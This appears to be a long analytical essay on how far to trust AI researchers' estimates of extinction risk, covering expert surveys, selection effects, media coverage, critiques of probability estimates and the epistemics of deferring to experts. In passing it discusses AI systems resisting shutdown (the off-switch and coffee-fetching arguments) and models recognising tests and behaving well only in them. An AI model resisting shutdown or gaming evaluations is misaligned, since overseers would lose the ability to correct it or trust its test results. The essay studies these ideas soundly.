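| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
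| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

How often researchers are cited makes almost no difference to how worried they are about AI risk. Researchers with long careers in their field seem a little less worried, and the share who are worried falls steadily with experience. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect.

The ten-point gap between the 20-year veterans and everyone else could easily be due to chance. The table omits group sizes, but when the same paper compares forecasts of AI's arrival by time in the field, it has data for only 208 people. If the table included about 50 20-year veterans, their 48% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, so the senior people who replied may not be typical.

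Even if the gap is real, it is small compared with the disagreement among the veterans. About half of them gave an outcome like human extinction at least a 5% chance. We can therefore infer very little about whether someone would give an estimate that high from the fact that they have worked in AI for decades.

Some other traits matter at least as much. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% for researchers who had studied in Asia and 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. It was 9% for people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% for those who had thought little about them. As in Field's survey, people may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried.

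According to a table in the paper's appendix, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes *more* than a 10% chance. This figure is best ignored, because it would mean the group's median was above 10%, and the median in the next table is 5%.

None of these polls separates out textbook authors or scholars trained in classical AI. The Expert Survey included a question for some respondents about which area of AI they had worked in longest. Its anonymised data are public, so someone could compare researchers in planning or logic with those in deep learning, but the published breakdowns don't. The closest published comparison is between venues. The 2022 survey covered only two machine learning conferences, while the 2023 survey added others, including two that cover the whole of AI. The answers about extinction hardly changed, but those broader conferences also publish a lot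 of deep learning research.

Müller and Bostrom came closer to comparing the two traditions. They asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level machines, and 21% of respondents chose logic-based systems, while 40% chose neural networks. They found no relevant correlation between these choices and respondents' later predictions. This is some evidence that a preference for classical methods doesn't determine what someone expects from AI. But only about 36 people chose logic-based systems, and they may not have trained in them.

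Older polls reached people whose experience was almost entirely with classical AI. One was taken at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, where the audience included every living participant in the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that founded the field, along with some graduate students. The question, like the one in Etzioni's poll, was about dates. When asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents said more than 50 years away and another 41% said never.

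In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. AI researchers were therefore already divided over a machine takeover before large language models existed, and more than a decade before Russell finished his doctorate.

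## How some opinions come to be heard and others do not

AI researchers have disagreed about the danger of AI for decades, but newspaper readers rarely learn how many hold each view. They hear from people who entered the field, stayed in it, spoke publicly and caught a journalist's attention. If worried people are more or less likely than others to do these things, the opinions readers see are not a representative sample of the opinions people hold. This is called a *selection effect*.

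### Who enters the field

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

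The least worried person in that group therefore gave the same figure as the median AI researcher in the Expert Survey. Unlike the survey's question, the summit's had a deadline, which should lower the answers, and covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war, which should raise them. Some respondents were also thinking mainly of disempowerment, and one put extinction itself below 10%. Even so, a gap this large probably comes mostly from who attended the summit.

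A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by its central figures to read, polled them, and then presented the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" believe. He guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking on the subject. One organiser replied that selecting people this way was fair for an event about existential risk. He added that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, that many people probably answered before reading them, and that the answers varied widely. Another commenter thought this reply missed the point, because several groups worry about existential risk and disagree with one another. An attendee estimated that about half of the groups he listed were decently represented.

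The complaint about the reading list applies mainly to a different survey question, which asked where to spend more effort. In response, 73% wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, which several of the memos had recommended. A few memos probably didn't change the 25% figure much, since most respondents had been thinking about the risk for years. The complaint about invitations is more serious, but broader invitations wouldn't necessarily have produced a lower figure. The second commenter's list includes campaigners for a pause in AI development and researchers close to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are more worried than almost anyone.

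Selection can also make a field look calmer. Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher who runs an AI education company, argues in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that talk of extinction scares young people away from AI. If he is right, the researchers who join are less worried on average than all the people who might have joined. Similarly, when a worried engineer moves from ordinary AI research to alignment, average worry rises among alignment specialists and falls among everyone else in the field, even though nobody has changed their mind.

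### Who answers surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take the 2023 Expert Survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it.

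A decade before Dietterich's refusal, a keynote speaker whom Müller and Bostrom invited to take their poll also refused, replying, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not answered, and three more replied. None of the three expected human-level machines later than the average respondent in their group did, but three people are too few to support a conclusion, and the follow-up did not compare how worried people were about AI.

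A modest difference in willingness to reply can badly distort a survey. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are worried about extinction. If 20% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply, the survey gets 60 worried replies and 70 unworried ones. Worried researchers would then make up 46% of respondents but only 30% of the field. The overall response rate would be 13%, close to the Expert Survey's 15%.

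Katja Grace, who leads the Expert Survey, thinks nothing like this happened. AI Impacts points out that the invitation was vague, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If questions about extinction put people off, more of them should have stopped when they came to one. The median was also unchanged among people who had hardly thought about the subject, which is further evidence against a large bias.

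Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. She also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people could make up about 10% of those who didn't reply, though she doubts the figure is that high. About 15,700 invited people did not respond, so 10% would be about 1,570. If all of them would have given an "extremely bad" outcome less than a 5% chance, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the share of researchers giving it at least a 5% chance falls from 57.8% to about 53%, which is still a majority.

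A stronger bias would overturn that majority. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, 57.8% of replies would correspond to about 41% of the field. The headline would then be wrong, but a very large minority would still take the danger seriously. Refusals like Dietterich's are therefore a reason to distrust the exact figures, but much less of a reason to think that hardly any researchers are worried.

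Senior people seem less likely to reply to surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email. The survey team found some support for this when it looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those in industry were 61% as likely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a 2019 survey, whose respondents were less cited and more often academics than those who did not reply.

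The highly cited researchers who replied were about as worried as the other respondents, but this can't show what those who didn't reply think. Dietterich, a senior scholar, refused because of his opinion of the subject, and comparing citation counts would not detect this.

The Harvard audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme case of self-selection. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the talk. Beforehand, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, which may be partly because respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% band, with most of the increase among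 people who knew less about the subject.

The same study allows a cleaner comparison, because it repeated the sentence from the 2023 extinction statement word for word. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with that sentence. Few of the people at the talk were undergraduates, and the surveys were two years apart, but a journalist who reported either result alone as "what people at Harvard think" would badly mislead readers.

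### Who speaks out

A week after the extinction statement appeared in 2023, Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He also relayed a claim by Chris Manning, a Stanford professor who studies language and AI, that the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" who build useful software, believe the risks can be mitigated and don't share the views of the loud people who talk about extinction.

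Jacob Coxon made the opposite claim about the frontier companies, saying that their senior staff hide their fear from the press. Jasmine Sun, a writer who has talked to many people in the industry, said it is "not an uncommon belief" among researchers at these companies that there is something like a 10% chance of AI killing everybody. She was speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages work on AI risk.

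Both claims could be true, since Manning was describing the whole field and Coxon two companies. Manning's is easier to test, because people who don't speak publicly can still answer a survey. The best evidence for it is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), which analysed responses from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk, and 4.0% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use, at 10.6%, was the most common worry, followed by misuse and misinformation. Asked about AI overall, 87% thought its benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

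This shows what researchers worry about most, not what they think could happen. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fake news, because it is already here. The Expert Survey also found that everyday dangers concerned more people. It asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys are therefore compatible, although their organisers criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think it was a mistake to treat researchers as forecasters. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan's response rate was only 4%. The published figure is 7.6%, but that appears to count everyone who started the survey, while the 4,260 responses in the analysis are about 4% of the people invited.

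Manning seems to be right that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. If he meant that most of them dismiss it, the Expert Survey contradicts him. His description is loose enough to cover many researchers in between, since someone can believe that the risks can be mitigated and still think there is a 5% chance that they won't be.

The claim that worried company staff stay silent is harder to check. Industry researchers who answered the Expert Survey anonymously gave the same median as academics, 5%, so there was no sign of a large hidden fear in 2023. But industry researchers were the least likely to reply, most of them don't build frontier models, and much has happened since. Axios reported in September 2026 that the dozens of insiders its reporters had talked to over several months sounded "increasingly spooked". These insiders were willing to talk to journalists, so they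 are also a selected group.

Signing an open letter is the easiest way for a researcher to speak out, but signatures are hard to interpret. In spring 2023, two MIT students contacted 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Their paper, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), reports that hardly any had signed in the hope of an actual pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a Rice University computer scientist known for his work on logic, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

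The signatories who answered a student's email gave reasons other than fear of extinction. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. The sample is small and those who replied may be unusual, but they know best why they signed. Their answers suggest that counting signatures exaggerates how many experts fear extinction. Not signing does not show that a researcher was unworried either, since someone who shared the fear might have thought a pause unworkable. The organisers had also approached hundreds of prominent researchers before publication, so the first names on the list partly reflect whom they chose to ask.

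### Whom journalists quote

The most detailed study of which AI scholars appear in the news is *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, from Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. It counted mentions in major news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited academic AI experts in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned scholars in each country received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. More than half of the scholars in each country had never been mentioned.

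The researchers found no significant relationship between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the news mentioned them. But scholars with ties to industry received 65% of the mentions while making up 16% of the sample. This may be because companies have large publicity departments, or because they hire academics who are already well known.

Journalists' working habits explain much of the concentration. One told the researchers that once you find somebody who "has got a plausible manner and speaks well", you stick to them, perhaps for too long. Others admitted reusing quotations from other outlets' articles, so one appearance tends to lead to more. Scholars' willingness to comment also matters. Wooldridge, one of the 150 British scholars, said in an interview for the study that he now saw being "a commentator on what's going on in AI" as part of his role, a view that many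 equally distinguished professors presumably don't share.

Reporters' habits help explain why phrases like "wrote the textbook" accompany alarming and reassuring opinions alike. A reporter has only a few words to explain why a stranger's opinion is worth reading, and can cite a famous book or university whatever the person thinks about extinction. Once one eminent scholar has given a warning, a reporter who wants balance needs someone of similar rank to disagree. Readers then see one professor on each side, whether the field is split evenly or nine to one. Reporters also keep using the same label when a scholar's message changes. Wooldridge was known for dismissing the risk of extinction, but in March 2026 RNZ's headline was "Oxford professor's AI disaster warning".

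The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* says that several studies found coverage to be generally positive and led by industry, so the press may not always have favoured alarm. In British coverage in 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Coverage changed to some extent with ChatGPT. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared articles on 18 popular news sites from the six months before and after its launch. They found that coverage grew tenfold, concentrated more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger.

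Some of the pessimism in news about AI has little to do with AI itself. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news tells more cautionary stories about AI than news elsewhere, but the difference shrank substantially once the researchers accounted for North American news being more negative in general.

Professors who write about AI in the press are not always computer scientists. In a sample of 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI, academics wrote 31, more than any other group, and they also wrote many of the articles on long-term risk. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that the academics writing about long-term risk were few and came from various disciplines, while the country's computer scientists showed little interest in the long term. A Swedish reader could easily have mistaken the views of a few scholars from other fields for those of AI researchers in general.

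Even a quotation from an AI researcher is weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks. In the Expert Survey, 2,704 people estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. One in ten, or about 270, put it at 25% or more, and about 1,140 put it below 5%. A newspaper could quote a different person from the first group every weekday for a year, or from the second group for even longer, and every article could be accurate. Readers would see alarmed professors quoted whether a tenth of the field agreed with them or half of it.

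Readers may also understand a number differently from the people who gave it. Axios points out that inside a company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Readers are more likely to compare it with a 10% chance that a plane will crash, which sounds like something an engineer has measured. Both readings get the number itself right, but the second suggests that much more is known about the risk.

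### Which way the filters push

Worried researchers are more likely to go into alignment work, so treating alignment specialists as representative of the whole field clearly makes the field look more worried than it is. Events and open letters have the same effect because they attract concerned people, and they also make those people's views look more uniform than they are. News coverage since ChatGPT has probably also made the field look more worried, at least in North America.

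Other filters make researchers look calmer than a fair sample would. If fear keeps young people out of AI, or drives worried staff out of the frontier companies, those who remain will be less worried on average. Each resignation removes a worried person from the company and puts them in the news. The Expert Survey may also have slightly understated concern, because researchers in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to reply, and those who had studied there gave a higher median estimate of the chance of extinction.

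Nobody has reliably measured how many people refuse surveys for Dietterich's reasons, or how many employees of AI companies keep their fears to themselves. The Reuters Institute's count of which scholars the news mentions stops in 2019, before reporters regularly covered extinction, and does not include what the scholars said. Nobody knows even the direction of the overall bias for senior generalists as a group. Russell and Wooldridge are both fluent, willing to speak publicly and easy to describe in a headline. That is enough to explain why the public hears from them so often, whether or not their colleagues agree with them.

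## Whether to defer at all, and how to set a weight

Russell and Wooldridge are easy to quote, but that is no reason to believe either of them. Some critics think readers should ignore every stated probability of extinction by AI. If these critics are right, nobody needs to work out how much weight a textbook author's estimate deserves.

### The case against everyone's numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask how people would react if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. People would demand evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to when the subject is AI. Most probabilities in public life come from some sound method, so even a made-up number looks more trustworthy than a vague worry.

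A forecaster can point to past cases to convince a sceptic. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. People have suggested several reference classes for human extinction by AI, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

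A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a tested theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones happen. They can also use some physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin farming worldwide. Russell sensibly took the asteroid risk as his limit for AI, since it is one of the few extinction risks that anyone can calculate. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

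Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that borrows a little from the asteroid method. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI programs forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and may learn something about larger ones from them. The programs put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. But small and large AI disasters may not come from the same process, as small and large asteroids do. If the accidents Wooldridge expects and the takeover Russell fears have different causes, people won't learn much about takeovers by counting accidents.

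Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only personal judgement and perhaps a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to show how little a record proves about rare events. Both know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million, and so can exaggerate a rare danger ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the difference in their Brier scores, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy.

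Some people who give estimates admit that their numbers are shaky. Harford quotes Hinton as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and then adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". People also interpret the figures very differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower.

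All this is a good reason not to treat anyone's 3% estimate as a measurement. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to the estimates only as a basis for public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. That obligation doesn't apply to a reader who is deciding what to believe or whether to change career.

Their uncertainty also applies to low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader replied below the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know which policies would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons why estimates might be too high, because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Russell puts that burden on the people who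 build the technology. Neither position needs an accurate probability, and expertise in AI can't settle which is fair.

The argument has little direct bearing on the three textbook authors, because none of them has published a number. They have described the kind of danger they expect, which may be more useful. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether that power would go into mainframes or into laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them much. Similarly, a reader who knew that the chance of an AI disaster was exactly 10% would still need to know whether to prepare for the failed software update that Wooldridge describes or the takeover that Russell describes.

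### When to trust an expert's intuition

When Wooldridge calls runaway self-improvement "deeply implausible", he is partly reporting how the idea strikes him after a long career in AI. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when such impressions deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying professionals' mistakes, and Gary Klein for studying the skill of people such as firefighters, but the psychologists agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn them.

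An experienced nurse can sense that an infant is gravely ill because sick infants show early signs and the nurse has seen many such infants. A share trader can't rely on public signs in this way, because if one reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert meets these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

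Kahneman and Klein also recall a study that is close to the case of the textbook authors. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various psychology experiments would need. When these experts relied on intuition, they got the answers wrong, although they knew how to calculate the right ones. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate instead. By the same reasoning, Russell's off-switch game deserves more trust than any hunch he may have about extinction, because other people can check the calculation.

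An engineer who trains networks every week meets both conditions for judging how the next training run will go. Nobody meets either condition for judging the risk of human extinction, because it has never happened and would leave no one to learn from it. This is true even of superforecasters, whose practice is with events such as elections and wars.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the ones he suspected, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill. An engineer whose models recognise tests and behave well in them may have a similar problem, because each good result adds to the engineer's unjustified confidence in the models.

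The philosopher Mizrahi is more pessimistic. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. That is hard to accept in the nurse's case, but it may be roughly right for predictions of extinction. Even then, it gives a reader little reason to ignore the experts, since the reader has the same biases and knows less.

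### A mathematician works through the arguments

Someone who distrusts both numbers and intuitions can still examine the reasons people give. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields medallist Gowers (2026) describes trying to do this. In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematics research for AI safety. When Tsimerman set up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel because, he says, he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He says he has no expertise in the subject.

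Gowers thinks of a debate like this one as a stack of layers. The bottom layer holds the arguments that first occur to people, the next holds the standard replies, the one above that holds the replies to those replies, and so on. He finds it disheartening when a climate denier repeats a bottom-layer argument, since anyone could find the reply in seconds. But he admits that until recently his own arguments against AI risk were of this kind.

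The dispute about whether AI would resist being switched off involves at least three arguments. The first is that only a machine programmed to protect itself would resist. Russell replies that a machine told to fetch the coffee would also have a reason to resist, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. The third is the objection that models in shutdown experiments may just have had conflicting instructions. A scholar who stops at the first argument might still be right, but hasn't given others much reason to think so.

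In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released. He suspects this was because he offered little beyond bottom-layer arguments, mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He had also avoided reading about the subject because he feared it would give him moral responsibilities. He wondered how he could face his small grandson if he believed there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did not try to reduce it.

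Gowers gives no probability of his own in explaining his approach and says he is too uncertain to argue for a particular position, so his account is weak evidence about the risk itself. It is better evidence about how much weight eminence deserves, because it shows that a brilliant scientist can hold a view on AI risk for years without knowing the standard replies to it. A reader can't tell from a Fields Medal or a famous textbook whether a scientist knows those replies.

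The layers test counts somewhat against Wooldridge. He says nobody has given him a plausible scenario, and he advises keeping AI away from anything lethal. Both points have well-known replies that his quoted remarks don't address, though an interviewer may not have given him room to. The test also has an obvious weakness, because people can have an answer to every criticism, as some astrologers do, and still be wrong.

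### Ignoring everyone is also a choice of weight

Gowers had a lifetime of experience judging difficult arguments, and a colleague gave him the right book, but he still didn't know how worried to be. A reader with no training in AI and one evening to study the question can't realistically be expected to do better.

Readers who refuse to defer to anyone keep the opinion they already had, which probably came from films, headlines or friends. They are giving the experts a weight of zero, and that is itself a judgement about the experts. It is correct only if scholars would be just as likely to warn us whether or not the danger was real.

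In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) takes a middle position. He agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI, so experts' best guesses may be the best evidence available. But he points out that analysts don't have to ask experts for a single probability. Readers can similarly ask which part of the danger a scholar is talking about and what would change the scholar's mind.

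### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Readers who decide to defer still have to choose between experts who disagree. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree with each side, what those other experts think of the rivals' competence, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

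Novices usually can't judge technical arguments directly, but Goldman thinks they can often notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. He admits that a polished debater can fake this. As an example of bias, he cites published studies of cancer drugs, where those paid for by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for those paid for by non-profits.

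Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them, because anyone may later be able to check claims that only experts can assess today. For example, few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe, but anyone there on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right.

Here is how the four groups do on the evidence available:

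| Kind of evidence | Senior generalists | Frontier practitioners | Alignment specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Good on goals, weaker on capability and access | Good on present models, weaker on society's response | Most detailed, but some are hard to test | Rely heavily on the world changing slowly |
| Agreement | Sharply divided | Divided | Mostly worried, but worry draws people in | Mostly low estimates, from people who know each other |
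| Competence, as other experts see it | Very high across AI | High for building models | Growing, with some work in leading journals | High for forecasting, not for AI |
| Interests | Reputations, research programmes, some fees | Pay, shares and loyalty to colleagues | Careers that depend on the danger | Few financial ones |
| Record | Few dated predictions | Quick feedback at work, few scored forecasts | Some successes and some surprises | Best overall, but too cautious about AI |

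No group does best on every row of the table. Superforecasters do best on the kind of evidence that Goldman values most, but in the 2022 tournament a good short-run record wasn't associated with any particular view of the long-run risks. That row therefore gives little help in deciding how much weight to give a group's opinions on long-run AI risk.

The senior generalists' strongest qualification is that other experts consider them competent, and the textbook is part of the evidence for this. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. Established experts award it when they are satisfied that someone has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A credential therefore partly reflects what experts considered fundamental when the person earned it. The people who awarded Russell and Norvig their doctorates in 1986 could not vouch for their understanding of large language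 models. Universities that still assign the textbook provide a more recent endorsement, but mainly of how well it teaches.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's tests can't serve their purpose because novices would need expertise to apply them. To know whether agreement among climate scientists means anything, a novice has to know how much those scientists ought to rely on one another. Track records can be just as hard to judge. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy concludes that people can use the tests only to extend their existing trust to new people and claims, which means that someone who trusts the wrong people will use the tests to find more of them.

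The brake pads are a good comparison for AI. If governments impose strict controls and no catastrophe follows, nobody could tell from this alone whether the controls were necessary, so Russell and Wooldridge could both claim to have been right.

Still, Levy writes mostly about disputes such as the one over climate change, in which one side has an incentive to imitate real expertise. The textbook authors aren't impostors, and some of the evidence about them is easy to check. Anyone can see that Wooldridge gave no date for the disaster he predicted, or that Musk paid Russell. Such facts won't identify the best expert, but they can show when a claim has little support.

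### Weight as a likelihood ratio

The weight an opinion deserves depends on how much more likely the person would be to express it if it were true than if it were false. Statisticians measure this with a *likelihood ratio*. For a warning, the ratio is the probability that the person would give the warning if the risk were high, divided by the probability that they would give it if the risk were low.

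Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, or odds of 1 to 4. A scholar then gives a warning that would be twice as likely in a high-risk world as in a low-risk one. The reader multiplies the odds by two, which gives 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

We can check this by imagining 100 possible worlds, of which 20 are high-risk and 80 are low-risk. If the scholar warns in 60% of the high-risk worlds and 30% of the low-risk ones, readers hear a warning in 12 high-risk worlds and 24 low-risk ones. A reader who hears a warning therefore has a 12 in 36, or one in three, chance of being in a high-risk world.

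A warning that a scholar would be equally likely to give whether or not the risk is high should not change the reader's estimate of the risk. If the reader starts with a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the scholar would warn 90% of the time in either case, then 100 cases would produce 90 warnings, 18 of them in high-risk cases, and the chance is still 20%. The same applies to warnings from people whose theory implies that both good and bad behaviour by chatbots is evidence of danger.

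Reassurance works the same way. If a scholar would be half as likely to call extinction implausible in a high-risk world as in a low-risk one, hearing them say so lowers the odds of a high-risk world from 1:4 (20%) to 1:8 (about 11%). A reader who gave equal and opposite weights to Russell's warning and Wooldridge's reassurance would end up where they started.

The ratio also explains why repeated warnings add so little evidence. Russell had made similar statements for years, so his warning at the trial in May 2026 was close to certain whatever had happened in AI that spring, and readers who already knew his views had little reason to change their own. His silence, or a sudden change of mind, would have been more informative. This is partly why Hinton's change of mind in 2023 deserved attention.

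Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which suggests that he believes what he says, but sincerity alone doesn't make the likelihood ratio large. The ratio depends on whether he would have come to the same belief even if the danger were small. A reader who thinks people with his temperament become alarmed either way should respect his honesty but barely change their estimate of the danger.

A reader should also avoid counting the same reason twice. Someone who has worked through the off-switch game and accepts its conclusion has already taken Russell's best evidence on that point into account, so his fame shouldn't make them more convinced.

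### Twenty scholars may count as two

Multiplying the odds once for each scholar who agrees can overstate the evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers would agree with the guru whether the guru was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

According to Goldman, a second opinion counts only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a second scholar would echo the first 80% of the time in both high-risk and low-risk worlds, the reader who moved from 20% to 33% after one warning stays at 33%. But if the second scholar checks the reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time in a high-risk world and 60% in a low-risk one, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 3:4, or a probability of about 43%.

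In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. One possible exception is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow. For example, a researcher who can't assess every argument about AI risk may still judge well which colleagues have thought about it carefully. This doesn't seem to undermine Goldman's formula, though, because such a follower would be more likely to follow someone who was right.

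If the judge in Musk's case had let Russell repeat Hinton's figure, jurors could have made a similar mistake by counting one expert's estimate as two.

Most scholars are neither independent nor slavish. They read the same papers and learned from the same teachers, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes. The average of many estimates is usually better than a single one because separate mistakes partly cancel out, but shared mistakes don't. If *n* scholars are equally reliable and the correlation between any two scholars' errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

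*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent scholars. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same error. For 20 scholars whose errors correlate at 0.5, the formula gives 20 / 10.5, or about two.

The odds depend heavily on whether the scholars' errors are correlated. Twenty independent warnings, each doubling the odds, would take a reader from 20% to near certainty, with odds of more than 250,000 to 1. If the errors correlate at 0.5 and follow a bell curve, the same twenty warnings would take the reader only to about 48%.

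Adding more scholars with the same background hardly helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand of them count as slightly less than two independent scholars. Adding one equally reliable person whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise that count by one. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among senior generalists, but people who trained in the same decade on the same methods can hardly be independent.

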